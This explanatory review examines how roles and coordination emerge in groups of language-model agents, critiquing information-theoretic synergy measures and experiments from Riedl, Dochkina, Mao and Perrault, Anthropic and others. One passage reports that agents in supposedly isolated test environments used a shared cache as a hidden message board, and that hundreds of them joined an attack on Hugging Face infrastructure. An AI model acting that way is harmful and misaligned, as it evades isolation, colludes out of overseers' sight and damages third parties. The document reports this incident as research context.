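The group hits the target half the time whichever number agent 1 picks. Each combination of agent 1's guess and the result has probability 1/4, which equals 1/2 × 1/2, so every logarithm in the formula is 0 and I(X₁; Y) = 0. The same holds for agent 2. The two guesses together determine the result. Each row has probability 1/4, while the probability of its pair of guesses times the probability of its result is 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8. The ratio is 2 in every row, and its logarithm is 1, so I(X₁, X₂; Y) = 1 bit. Neither guess alone gives any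 information about the result, so the whole bit is synergy.

Agents can have high synergy and still coordinate badly. The coin-tossing agents have as much synergy as this game allows, yet they miss half the time. If they settled into roles, with one always choosing 3 and the other always choosing 4, they would never miss. But all the mutual information, including the synergy, would fall to zero, because the measure can only detect structure in choices that vary.

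### Tests for a group of ten

Riedl first subtracts an equal share of the target from each guess. With ten agents and a target of 60, for example, a guess of 8 becomes +2. The main analysis then sorts these values into "low" and "high" and applies three tests:

- The emergence capacity test measures how much synergy two agents' current guesses carry about the same two agents' next guesses. The group's score is the median over all pairs.
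- The practical criterion uses the group's error V, the difference between the sum and the target. It calculates I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁), where the sum runs over the agents. A positive score means that the current error predicts the next one better than the agents' separate contributions do when added together.
- The coalition test measures how well three agents' current guesses jointly predict the group's next error, a quantity called I₃. A second figure, G₃, subtracts what the most informative pair among the three already predicts.

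A separate regression checks for lasting differences between agents. It tests whether some consistently guess higher than others or change their guesses at different rates as the game goes on.

Information estimates from short games tend to be too high, so Riedl compares them with estimates from shuffled data. Shuffling guesses between agents removes lasting identities, and shifting or shuffling the rounds disrupts the timing of the agents' responses to one another.

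### Three sets of instructions

The main experiment used 600 groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents. The agents saw only "too high" or "too low" and did not know how many others were playing. In the plain condition, the prompt stated the group's goal and told every agent to start with binary search, which means guessing the midpoint of the remaining range. This advice encourages the identical responses that make a group overshoot. In Riedl's simulations, agents that followed it mechanically succeeded only when the target was divisible by the number of agents.

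The second condition added a persona to each agent's prompt, such as a Serbian quantum-computing engineer who likes classical music. The third kept the personas and added an instruction to reason about what other agents might guess, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. The prompt also included the words "Consider what roles other agents might be playing" and an instruction for each agent to adapt to complement the group.

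The third prompt therefore asked for complementary roles but left each agent to work out its own, which makes it a borderline case of emergent roles. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) points out a more general limit: Riedl's agents know that a group exists and are instructed to help it reach the target. The experiment cannot show that agents would coordinate without such instructions.

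The table summarises the results for GPT-4.1. A small p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce such a strong result.

| Result | Plain | Personas | Personas and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant synergy between pairs | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Practical criterion above zero | p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | p = 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | p = 0.02 |
| I₃ above zero | p = 0.97 | p = 0.85 | p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
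| Lasting differences between agents | Fewest | More | Most |

Personas made lasting differences between agents more common. Some agents justified a guess by citing their character's experience, including one that mentioned herding cattle. Neither the particular personas in a group nor their diversity had a detectable effect on the group's success or synergy. Riedl suggests that any distinct identities give the agents a basis for their differences.

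Also asking the agents to think about others made lasting differences even more common and strengthened the relationship between the agents' guesses and the group's next error. Riedl concludes that only this condition produced complementary roles, but the evidence for complementarity is indirect. G₃ was about zero, so three agents predicted the error no better than the best pair among them, and Riedl attributes the groups' stability to largely redundant alignment. Significant synergy between pairs was also least common in this condition. In a summary of the paper, Riedl (2026) describes both synergy measures as significantly elevated when agents think about others, but the paper's own evidence for synergy is weakest in that condition.

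The agents' explanations also suggest that agents can differ from one another without understanding why differences help. One agent in the third condition chose 8 to "cover the lower part" in case another picked 9 or 10. Covering different parts of a range makes sense when each player searches for the number separately, but in this game the guesses are added together.

Success rates were similar in all three conditions. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but their interaction did (p = 0.014). Each one-unit increase in redundancy raised the effect of synergy on the odds of success by 27%. Riedl interprets this as a benefit of combining a shared direction with different contributions.

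Failed groups play longer and so have more time to develop structure. Riedl therefore measured synergy and redundancy over only the first ten rounds and reweighted the data to account for the 23% of groups that had finished earlier. He also estimated that the request to think about others raised success by about 3 percentage points through its effect on synergy, but this estimate narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.053).

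### Doubts about the synergy figures

Each group produces very little data. With two categories, a pair of agents has four possible combinations of current guesses and four of next guesses, which makes 16 cells. A game of 15 rounds provides only 14 transitions to fill them. Riedl adds half a count to every cell to reduce the bias from this, but no correction can recover much detail from so few observations.

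The conclusions also depend on the baseline. When Riedl sorted the guesses into three categories and removed each agent's linear trend, synergy between pairs was significant in the plain and persona conditions but not in the third condition (p = 0.99). It was significant only in the third condition (p = 0.025) when the baseline was simulated agents that follow binary search without coordinating. This second baseline is more relevant because it removes patterns that agents produce just by following the feedback. Still, a p-value of 0.025 is modest support when a paper reports so many tests.

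For the practical criterion, only about 3.5% of individual groups had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. The result is strong only when Riedl combines all the groups, which suggests a slight shift across many of them. However, a low score on this kind of measure does not rule out synergy. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) explains that subtracting the separate contributions of two sources from their joint information gives synergy minus redundancy, and redundancy is probably high among ten agents that respond to the same feedback.

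The definition of redundancy causes a deeper difficulty. Researchers can calculate I(X₁; Y), I(X₂; Y) and I(X₁, X₂; Y), but these three quantities do not determine the four parts. Rearranging the equations gives

Syn = I(X₁, X₂; Y) − I(X₁; Y) − I(X₂; Y) + Red,

so anyone who assumes more redundancy also finds more synergy. For each possible outcome, Williams and Beer take the smallest amount of information that any source provides, and then average over the outcomes. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* (2012) argues that this does not fully capture the concept of redundancy.

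Williams and Beer's definition of redundancy could make the emergence capacity test find synergy between agents that never interact. If two agents ignore each other and always repeat their last choice, with all four combinations of "low" and "high" equally common, each agent's current choice provides 1 bit about the pair's next choices, and together they provide 2. The definition sets redundancy at 1 bit, so the formula gives 2 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 bit of synergy. Comparing the result with data that keep each agent's habits but misalign the agents in time would guard against this error. Riedl's other comparison, which shuffles the rounds in blocks of two, is less effective because it also breaks up the agents' own habits.

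Riedl repeats the analysis with redundancy redefined as the smaller of I(X₁; Y) and I(X₂; Y). Riedl calls this a conservative check because the definition tends to overestimate redundancy. But by the formula above, overestimating redundancy raises the synergy estimate, so the check is not conservative for synergy.

Riedl and Rosas (2026) accept in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* that no definition of redundancy is best for every purpose, and that the researcher must also choose the parts, target and timescale. They still argue that a system is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes relevant to its task. The emergence capacity test does not measure this directly, because it predicts the agents' next guesses, not the group's error.

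### The game with other models

Riedl also ran 100 groups per condition with each of four other models. The table gives success rates and, in brackets, the share of groups that showed lasting differences between agents.

| Model | Plain | Personas | Personas and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% (86%) | 14% (92%) | 5.5% (80%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% (68%) | 59% (77%) | 61% (86%) |
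| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% (64%) | 75% (77%) | 71% (86%) |
| Qwen3 | 51% (89%) | 71% (94%) | 58% (97%) |

Lasting differences between agents are not enough for a group to succeed. With the small Llama model, agents differed in most groups, but the groups kept overshooting and nearly always failed. Groups with personas succeeded more often in all four models, most clearly in Qwen3 and Gemini. Also asking agents to think about others raised success further only in the larger Llama model, by just 2 percentage points.

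Qwen3 often got stuck in its reasoning. An agent might find that 8 had been too low and 9 too high, then reread the instructions because no whole number lies between them. It did not infer that the other agents' guesses had changed. Riedl added a line telling Qwen3 agents to repeat their last guess if they reconsidered it more than once. The stable members of large human groups also held their guesses steady, so this instruction may have produced part of the coordination.

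Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj (2026) tested the game independently in *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination*. They matched the group sizes and targets of the 2011 student experiment and used Llama 3.3, Gemini 2.0 Flash and two DeepSeek models. They measured how players changed their guesses but did not calculate synergy, so their study is not a direct replication.

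In large groups that saw the exact error, 19% of human players kept the same number for a whole game, but no agent ever did. Human groups corrected about 77% of an error on average, while model groups corrected about 139% and so tended to overshoot. People also improved over successive games, whereas the models mostly did not.

The models were slower than people in some comparisons but not all. When the only feedback was "too high" or "too low", small groups of DeepSeek-V3 agents that reasoned step by step needed 6.72 rounds on average. Maini and colleagues give 9.29 rounds for groups of students, but Roberts and Goldstone had reported 6.78 for the same groups. If the original figure is correct, the agents were only 0.06 rounds faster.

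Maini and colleagues also asked agents to develop a consistent role that differed from the others' roles, and showed them the group's previous sum. The groups took longer in five of six comparisons. This is evidence against simply asking agents to take on roles, but it does not directly contradict Riedl's result, because these groups had only two or three agents and no personas. Small human groups also did not develop the division of labour seen in large ones. Mixing different models made behaviour more varied but did not improve performance.

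Training had a clearer effect. Maini and colleagues rewarded a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model for keeping its previous guess when it gave a coherent reason. During training, the probability of keeping a guess rose from near 0 to almost 100%. Groups with intermediate probabilities often solved the most games, as expected if some agents need to keep their guesses while others change theirs. Such groups would not need lasting roles, because a different random subset of agents could change their guesses in each round.

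## Agents that choose or learn their own roles

Riedl asked agents to complement one another and let each one work out how. Other experiments from 2026 also leave the roles open. In some, agents pick a role for each task or respond to what others have left in a shared environment. In one, researchers train agents until they behave differently from one another.

### Picking a role for each task

*Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, by Victoria Dochkina, tests how much freedom a group of agents should have. The tasks imitate business problems, such as reviewing the security of a software interface or settling a dispute between a chief executive, a finance chief and the legal department. Dochkina used eight models and groups of 4 to 256 agents. The paper reports a total of 25,000 task runs, although the three series it lists add up to 20,810.

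The main comparison is between four protocols, or sets of rules for who decides what and when. The quality scores in the table come from a pilot with eight GPT-4.1-mini agents. Another model rated each solution from 1 to 4 on each of four criteria (accuracy, completeness, coherence and practical usefulness), and Dochkina divided the total by 16, so scores run from 0.25 to 1.

| Protocol | How agents get their roles | Quality |
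|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One agent assigns roles to the others, which then work in parallel | 0.640 |
| Sequential | Agents act in a fixed order; each reads the finished work of those before it, then picks a role or sits out | 0.724 |
| Broadcast | All agents announce a role at once, then decide after seeing the announcements | 0.510 |
| Shared | All agents choose at once, using a record of roles from earlier tasks | 0.503 |

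Sequential scored 44% higher than Shared, and Dochkina attributes the gap to duplicated roles. Copies of one model that choose at the same moment from the same information tend to choose alike, as in the guessing game. In Sequential, an agent that can read a finished security analysis has a reason to do something else.

In a later test with 16 agents, Sequential beat Coordinator by 14.1% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, 12.4% with DeepSeek v3.2 and 12.2% with GLM-5. This doesn't show that choosing roles works better than being assigned them, because the two protocols also differ in what agents can read. The tenth agent in Sequential builds on nine finished contributions, while agents in Coordinator work in parallel and can't see one another's results. The comparison did not include a fixed order with assigned roles, as in ChatDev, which would separate the two effects.

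Agents under Sequential could also sit out. In one experiment, 38 of the 60 agents that contributed nothing had chosen to withdraw, whereas under Coordinator the coordinator had excluded all 60. In groups of 256, about 45% of agents were idle. These groups worked on the simplest tasks, which have only three to five steps, so most agents had little to add. The protocol allowed agents to withdraw but had no rule for which ones should.

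### Thousands of role names

The experiment produced 5,006 different role names with eight agents and 5,010 with 64, so the number of names is a poor measure of how finely a group divides its work. More than half of the names (54%) occurred only once.

Dochkina tracks roles with an index called RSI, expanded in a figure caption as "Role Stability Index". The paper gives no formula, but Dochkina interprets a value near zero as agents reinventing their specialisation for every task. For example, an agent might call itself a migration planner on one task, a compliance analyst on the next and a cost modeller on the third. An index of stability would be 0 for that agent, because it never kept a role, and 1 for an agent that was the compliance analyst all three times.

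Under Sequential the index tends to zero, as one would expect from the design. The agents run on the same model, and the protocol gives them the current task and their predecessors' work on it, but no record of what they did before. Only its place in the order could tie an agent to an earlier role. Role names are also free text, so if the index compares them exactly, it counts a change from "security architect" to "lead security architect" as a new role even though the job is the same.

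In another part of the study, agents built up skill profiles and received subtasks that matched them. An agent that happened to handle a legal question early on would get more legal questions, which would reinforce its role. The index rose from 0.750 with 4 agents to 0.906 with 64. However, the paper also reports that 75% of roles were unique with 4 agents and 91% with 64, so the index may measure how much agents differ from one another in this part of the study and how long they keep a role in the other.

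Agents that take new role names for each task are best understood as dividing labour without specialising. Within a task, one agent may examine the law while another estimates the costs, and the group benefits if their contributions really differ. Specialisation requires that difference to last from one task to the next, but these agents start afresh each time, so their roles fail the test for emergent roles. Dochkina considers this fluidity an advantage, which may well be right, but that is an argument that these agents don't need to specialise.

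### When fixed roles did better

Dochkina also compared free choice with fixed roles in groups of eight agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.594 when its agents chose freely and 0.574 with fixed roles. GLM-5 also scored 0.574 with fixed roles but only 0.519 with free choice. Dochkina concludes that self-organisation works only above a certain level of capability, because weaker models can't judge their own competence, reason through enough steps or follow the protocol precisely.

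The evidence for a threshold is weak because it comes from two models, and Claude gained only 0.020 from free choice. GLM-5, which was supposedly not capable enough to organise itself, also did 12.2% better under Sequential, which let it choose its role, than under Coordinator. A more cautious reading is that GLM-5 could choose a useful role when it could read what others had done, and did worse in the free-form setting.

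The withdrawal figures are also hard to interpret. Dochkina writes that models below the threshold sit out too often and leave parts of the task undone. But GLM-5's agents sat out only 0.8% of the time, compared with 8.6% for Claude's. If GLM-5's agents misjudged their competence, they did so by taking part when they had nothing to add.

### Coordination through a shared environment

Sequential works because each agent can see what the others have already done. Biologists use the term stigmergy for coordination through traces of earlier work. They first described it in termites, which build a nest without a plan or messages by responding to what other termites have already built.

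In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson and colleagues tested whether language models would coordinate without knowing that other agents existed. Each of four agents got a short arithmetic task and a place to store notes. The prompt described this store as the agent's own workspace, but all four agents shared it. Two of them each had half of the same problem. In one run, the first agent had to find the digit sum of 861298, which is 34, and the second that of 659838, which is 39. Both had to report the product of the two sums, 1,326, but each had only its own number.

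The agents looked in the empty store, saved their own results under the labels from the task, looked again and found the missing half. Both agents gave the right answer in 49 of 50 runs of one version of the experiment and in 47 of 50 runs of another, separately built version. When each agent had a private store, they never both gave the right answer.

This behaviour depended on one line of the prompt, which told agents to "check your workspace again before submitting". Without it, a GPT-6 Astra agent read another's entry in 1 of 50 runs instead of all 50, in both versions. The agents still looked at the store when they started, but it was empty then. The task also gave the two halves matching labels, so an agent could recognise what it needed. The designers had already split the work, so the agents' own contribution was to use a number that another agent had written.

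A shared store can have this effect even when nobody wants it to. Abrahamsson and colleagues cite an incident from July 2026 in which agents in OpenAI's supposedly isolated test environments used a shared software cache as a message board. Investigators counted about 1,200 agents on the board, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

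### SwarmWorld

In *SwarmWorld* (2026), Pal, Wang and Buehler let societies of agents build on one another's traces. Envisioning's glossary entry on the study, also titled *SwarmWorld* (2026), describes hundreds of initially identical agents in a simulated landscape with materials and a fixed set of actions. The agents design devices and write the programs that control them. The researchers then remove the agents and expose the devices to disturbances that the agents had never seen. The simulator alone determines whether a device works, so agents can't get a good result through persuasion.

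The agents became explorers, builders, caretakers and coordinators without being assigned these roles. They could communicate, but most reuse of technology began when an agent came across an existing device. In a note on the paper, Downes (2026) quotes its description of "persistent, modular technological neighborhoods", which a few well-connected agents linked together.

These roles are more plausibly emergent than Dochkina's, since nobody told the agents to take one. It is less clear whether the roles lasted. Envisioning reports that agents changed roles as the society's technology matured, which makes sense because an agent can't be a caretaker until there is something to maintain. An agent that explores early and repairs devices later is responding to what is needed at the time. If most agents switched like this, the roles would describe stages in the society's development better than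 they describe individual agents. As in Project Sid, the agents may also have recalled familiar roles from their training text.

Pal, Wang and Buehler compared the societies with a strong baseline in which agents searched separately and only the best result counted. The societies developed a broader and more resilient range of technologies, but the separate searchers remained competitive at finding the single best device. They call this a "bounded form of swarm advantage", in a passage that Downes quotes. The pattern is plausible because failed attempts do no harm when only the best device counts, and agents that work alone are less likely to copy one another's mistakes. A range of devices that must keep working benefits more from agents that find, repair and improve what others have built.

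The comparison tests the benefit of sharing a world but doesn't isolate the benefit of roles. Agents that all behaved alike might also have produced a broader range of devices than agents working alone, by copying one another's.

### How training can produce different roles

So far, the agents' differences have come from text or the surrounding world, but training can store a difference in the model itself. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, Mao and Perrault (2026) trained teams of models with 2 to 4 billion parameters to play simple video games. One of the games is Cleanup, in which seven agents share an orchard and a river. Apples grow only while the river is fairly clean, so an agent has to clean it, but cleaning earns no apples directly.

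At each decision, a program gave the agent a short list of currently possible actions, such as eating a particular apple, cleaning a patch of dirt or going to the river. The model picked one, and the program worked out the route. Each agent also had its own adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to a fixed base model that all the agents shared.

Training used the team's total score. In each round, the team played the game several times, and the training program compared each result with the average:

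Aₖ = (Rₖ − μ) / σ

Here Rₖ is the team's score in game k, μ is the mean score of the round and σ is the standard deviation. Suppose a team plays four games and collects 0, 0, 0 and 8 apples. The mean is 2 and the standard deviation is about 3.46, so the last game gets +1.73 and the others get −0.58. Training then makes every agent more likely to repeat what it did in the last game. If agent 4 cleaned while agent 1 ate, agent 4's adapter moves towards cleaning and agent 1's towards eating. A difference that began by chance can grow over many rounds.

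When the whole team shares one adapter, both adjustments change the same weights and interfere with each other. Mao and Perrault tested this variant and others with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table gives averages over 20 games. The second column of results comes from Overcooked, in which two cooks make and deliver soup.

| Version | Apples in Cleanup | Soups delivered in Overcooked |
|---|---|---|
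| Untrained, with the menu | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| Trained, one shared adapter, with the menu | 0.10 | 2.25 |
| Trained, private adapters, written commands instead of a menu | 59.70 | 0.00 |
| Trained, private adapters, with the menu | 93.25 | 6.80 |

With the full method, the seven agents in Cleanup split into three eaters, three cleaners and one that hardly moved. The eaters collected about 57 to 60 apples each and the cleaners none. These counts total about 175 apples, nearly twice the team's average, so they probably cover more than one game. Movement maps show the eaters in the orchard and the cleaners along the river.

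No prompt or code named these roles, and they persist from one game to the next in the trained weights, so they meet the test for emergent roles more fully than the other examples in this section. Private adapters allowed the agents to differ but did not guarantee it. When agents wrote their commands freely instead of choosing from the menu, all seven ate apples, and which agent ate the most changed from game to game. Mao and Perrault checked the detailed division of roles in only one training run, so other runs may not split the agents three, three and one.

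This training removed the conflict between individual and group interests that researchers often use Cleanup to study. Every agent learned from the team's total, so an apple eaten by another agent counted as much as one it ate itself. The team therefore solved a coordination problem, even though the cleaners' behaviour looks like a sacrifice. The result doesn't show that a cleaner would keep cleaning if training rewarded it only for its own apples.

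### High rewards with no hand-offs

In Overcooked, the score rose without the same division of labour. The cooks put three onions in a pot, cook the soup, put it in a dish and deliver it. In the first kitchen, Asymmetric Advantages, each cook can reach everything it needs to make soup alone. Training raised the team's deliveries from 0.20 to 6.80, but neither cook passed anything to the other across a counter. One cook chose to load onions about 69% of the time and also did the later steps, while the other chose to wait 72% of the time.

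The reward measures how much soup the kitchen produces, so it can't show whether the agents needed each other. Both agents receive the same reward whichever of them earns it, and training therefore reinforces whatever an agent was doing while the team did well, including standing still.

Mao and Perrault tested each trained agent alone. In the Asymmetric Advantages kitchen, one delivered 4 soups and the other 2, so each had learned the whole job. They then used a second kitchen, Forced Coordination, where one side has the ingredients and the other has the pots and the serving window. The trained pair delivered 7.57 soups on average there, and neither agent delivered any alone.

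| Kitchen | Together | First agent alone | Second agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 6.80 | 4 | 2 |
| Forced Coordination | 7.57 | 0 | 0 |

The second kitchen's layout explains the zeros there, since no cook could make soup in it alone, however well trained. The 7.57 result is the evidence of coordination, because the agents could reach it only by handing over ingredients.

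The result for the first kitchen is less clear-cut than Mao and Perrault's description of one worker and one idler suggests. If the second cook had contributed nothing, the first should have delivered about as many soups alone as the pair did together, but it delivered only 4. The two solo results add up to 6, close to the pair's 6.80, which suggests that both cooks did some useful work side by side. They may also have helped each other without using a counter. Mao and Perrault's printed prompt shows that both cooks could reach the same two pots, so one cook could have delivered a soup containing the other's onion.

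Reward can also understate a change in behaviour. In the game Commons Harvest, apples grow back only if agents leave some on a patch. Training raised the number of apples eaten by 28%, from 76.73 to 98.29. The untrained team destroyed all six patches by about halfway through the game, whereas the trained team kept about 2.5 alive until the end. Roughly two agents harvested while the others waited. Waiting preserved the patches here, but in the first kitchen it mostly meant that a cook was idle. Counting who does what can't distinguish these cases without also testing what happens when an agent is absent.

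### Large models trained to delegate

Companies now train much larger models to delegate work. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* predicted that such training would replace hand-written roles. Its main example of the older approach was Anthropic's Claude Research, whose prompts defined a search agent and a citations agent and specified how many agents to start.

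Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 is the best-documented case of the newer approach. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) identifies it as the only public industrial example in its collection whose developer reports training the orchestrator by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). The orchestrator's possible actions include creating subagents, helpers that each work on one part of the task. Moonshot reports up to 100 subagents and 1,500 coordinated steps for K2.5, and up to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps for its successor, K2.6.

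An orchestrator could learn to start helpers that contribute nothing. Moonshot's training uses a measure called Critical Steps to penalise work that only appears to run in parallel. Schmid, in *How Kimi, Cursor, and Chroma Train Agentic Models with RL*, adds that the model trained with the same tools and prompts it uses in the finished product, and was rewarded mostly for results that a program could check.

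Running more subagents at once does not necessarily save more time. *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of models as orchestrators, measures the average number of subagents running at once and how much faster they finish than they would one after another. Kimi K2.5 ran the most subagents at once, but its speedup was no greater than that of Claude Sonnet 4.6, which ran slightly fewer.

Sakana AI trained a small model, the Conductor, to manage larger models from several companies. According to the paper *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, the Conductor sends a simple factual question to one model but sets up planners, coders and verifiers for a hard programming problem. In *General learned delegation by clones* (2026), a model learns to delegate to copies of itself. All the copies share their weights and learn from one reward for the whole task, the arrangement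 that failed in Cleanup. It has a better chance here because the main agent gives each copy its own subtask and context, so the copies can behave differently with the same weights.

Less is public about the training of the leading American models. OpenAI's documentation describes a mode, available with GPT-6.2 Astra and several other models, in which a root agent creates subagents, assigns their tasks and combines their results. By default, up to three subagents work at once. They use the same model and tools as the root agent, so their roles come from the text it sends them. The documentation does not explain how the models learned to do this, and *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Family, New Ways to Train Robots, Models Invoking Models* lists the training methods of the GPT-5.6 models as undisclosed. A product's ability to start subagents isn't evidence that its model was trained to do so, since a prompt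 can produce the same behaviour. The review that singles out Kimi does not count the subagents in Anthropic's Claude Code as evidence of such training.

In all these systems, a model divides the work into roles, which ChatDev's designers did by hand. The subagents' roles are still assigned, because each subagent starts with an instruction. The orchestrator has learned through training when and how to divide the work, but developers can also make that decision themselves. In one of OpenAI's examples, the developer's request asks for three agents to review a program for correctness, security and missing tests.

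### AI Village

AI Village runs agents for months with few instructions about how to organise themselves. AI Digest, a project that tracks AI capabilities, started it with four agents that ran for two hours a day. *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* (Kozobarich, 2026) reports that it had grown to 27 agents running for eight hours a day. Each agent has its own virtual computer, and they communicate by group chat, email and shared documents. They usually get a common goal for one to three weeks, such as opening merchandise shops or reducing global poverty, and sometimes choose their own goals.

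Kozobarich, who followed the project as an outside observer, compares it to a field site. The project has no control group, and the number of agents, their models and their goals have all changed over time. If one agent repeatedly took the lead, an observer could not tell whether the group, the goal or the model was the cause. El Kandoussi's group chat shows how much the choice of models alone can matter.

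The observations are more useful for understanding what might prevent lasting roles. After every 40 actions, an agent decides what to add to its memory file, and condenses the file when it grows too long. The next session starts from that summary. The summary can keep a conclusion such as "that issue has been resolved" but lose the doubts about it, and other agents may then build on that conclusion. An agent's role would also have to be preserved in these summaries to last across sessions.

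The agents try to compensate by writing many handoff notes, guides for newcomers and lists of lessons, but they then fail to show newcomers the guides, and they relearn the same lessons. They can search the Village's history, but Kozobarich finds that they seldom do so. An experiment by Abrahamsson and colleagues suggests a possible reason. GPT-6 Astra's agents almost never found their partner's result unless the prompt told them to look again.

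## Agent groups with shared, separate and conflicting goals

The agents in AI Village usually pursue a goal that the organisers set for all of them. But many people now run agents for their own purposes, and these agents can meet in the same codebase, calendar or budget. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments with one goal for the whole group and others with contradictory instructions. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) examines a case in between, where each agent acts for a different person and those people's wishes conflict only in part. Neither study varies the goals while holding the task fixed, so differences between the experiments may also come from the tasks and the models.

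### A shared goal and separate pieces of work

Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt, which asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual computer and could post on a shared forum. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided whether each reported flaw was real and new. For comparison, Anthropic also had independent agents each search a different section of the code.

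With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21, but the group used 27 million tokens, compared with 6.5 million for the independent agents. The independent agents were told to search each project's core directories, whereas the group could search anywhere and found about half of its flaws outside those directories.

| Comparison | Group with forum | Independent agents |
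|---|---|---|
| All flaws | 266 | 21 |
| Flaws per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |
| Flaws per million tokens, core directories only | About 4.9 | 3.2 |

The group is still slightly ahead in the last row. Its lead over 6.5 million tokens is about 32 flaws to 21, which could be due to chance, and Anthropic describes the two methods as comparable on this measure. The group may have benefited from being free to choose where to search. Independent agents might have benefited just as much, but the comparison did not include any with that freedom.

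The group found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21, with only 12 appearing in both sets. Anthropic takes the small overlap as a sign that the methods complement each other, though the group found 254 flaws that the independent agents missed, and the independent agents found only 9 that the group missed.

The agents in the group built tools for themselves and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. Since they all had the same prompt, these specialisms are good candidates for emergent roles. Anthropic gives no figures for how many agents specialised or for how long, so it is hard to say how far the division of labour went. Specialisation also can't have helped much in the core directories, unless the effort of reading the forum and reviewing other agents' findings cancelled out the gain.

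Anthropic expects specialised, coordinated groups to overtake uncoordinated search. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson accepts that the two methods found similar numbers of flaws for the same number of tokens. But he argues that coordination would matter more in a real attack, because a group can do more before defenders respond and one agent can tell another what to look for.

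### When one agent's work affects another's

When agents search for flaws, one agent's oversight does not hinder the others' searches. To study work whose parts depend more on each other, Anthropic had groups of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game for the web. It used five Claude models and three prompts. In the first prompt, Anthropic told the agents to form teams and work together. In the second, it also specified which kinds of team to form, such as programming, art direction and play-testing. In the third, it made one agent the chief executive and told the others to take assignments from that agent.

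The choice of prompt made little difference. All the games were bad, with baffling interfaces and speeds that didn't suit human players. This result is weak evidence against assigned roles, because every group failed, so the test couldn't show which was better organised.

Anthropic therefore also measured how the agents worked together. One measure was the share of pull requests, or proposed changes to the code, that the agents merged into the common program. The other was code sharing. If an agent wrote a fraction w of a file, others wrote 1 − w of it, and the agent's score averages this second figure over all its files, weighted by w:

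Sharing = Σ w(1 − w) / Σ w

An agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another scores (0.09 + 0.09) / 1 = 0.18. A score of 0 means the agent never touched a file that anyone else had worked on.

Groups of 80 agents running the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, worked on the same files and opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively. They merged few of these requests, because many changes conflicted and the agents then abandoned those changes. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, mainly because each agent stuck to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 merged most of its changes while sharing a fair amount of code. Merge rates alone would therefore overstate how well Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview collaborated, since their agents mostly avoided working together. Dividing work this way can be sensible, provided that somebody makes sure the pieces fit together.

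Stanford researchers saw similar trouble in pairs of agents. They assembled more than 650 programming tasks in which two agents had to collaborate and their changes were likely to conflict. In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, Zhu, one of the researchers, blames training that does not teach models to use language socially.

Some collisions in Anthropic's experiments happened because copies of the same model made the same choices, as in Riedl's guessing game. In an early version of the game task, 30 agents started at the same time, and 18 of them created a code branch named "mvp-game-loop". In another project, an engineer at Anthropic prevented such duplication with a rule in the harness. Before starting a task, an agent claims it by writing a text file that the others can see.

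Agents with a common goal may also fail to pool what they know. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts known to all four agents favoured the worse option, while the facts known to only one agent favoured the better one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option in about 85% of 400 runs, compared with 17 to 36% for groups of the other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Four agents voting at random would reach a majority for the better option 31% of the time, so discussion helped most of the models little or not at all.

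### One agent for each user

Paliskara and colleagues built four simulated environments in which several users share something scarce:

- **API key:** 4 to 16 researchers have jobs to run overnight, and their shared token budget can't cover all of them.
- **Merge queue:** four programmers each want a fix merged before a software release, but the machines that test the fixes don't have time for every one.
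- **Clinic:** urgent patients need appointments on a full calendar, so the clinic has to move routine ones.
- **Personal assistant:** 4, 8 or 16 people share a food order, a restaurant reservation or a trip, and one of them has a particular request, such as only a side dish.

In the team condition, each user has a separate agent, and the agents can message one another. In the coordinator condition, a single agent handles every user's requests. Silent teams have no channel for messages. Paliskara and colleagues ran up to five models in each environment: Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5, two versions of GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.8-max.

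The table compares the coordinator with the team that could exchange messages. For the first two environments, it gives the value of the completed work as a percentage of the best possible result. For the clinic, it gives the percentage of cases in which the urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

| Environment | Scenarios | Coordinator, Opus 5 | Team, Opus 5 | Coordinator, Sonnet 5 | Team, Sonnet 5 |
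|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| API key | 25 | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merge queue | 3 | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 24 | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the 25 personal-assistant scenarios, the coordinator honoured the special request about twice as often as the team did.

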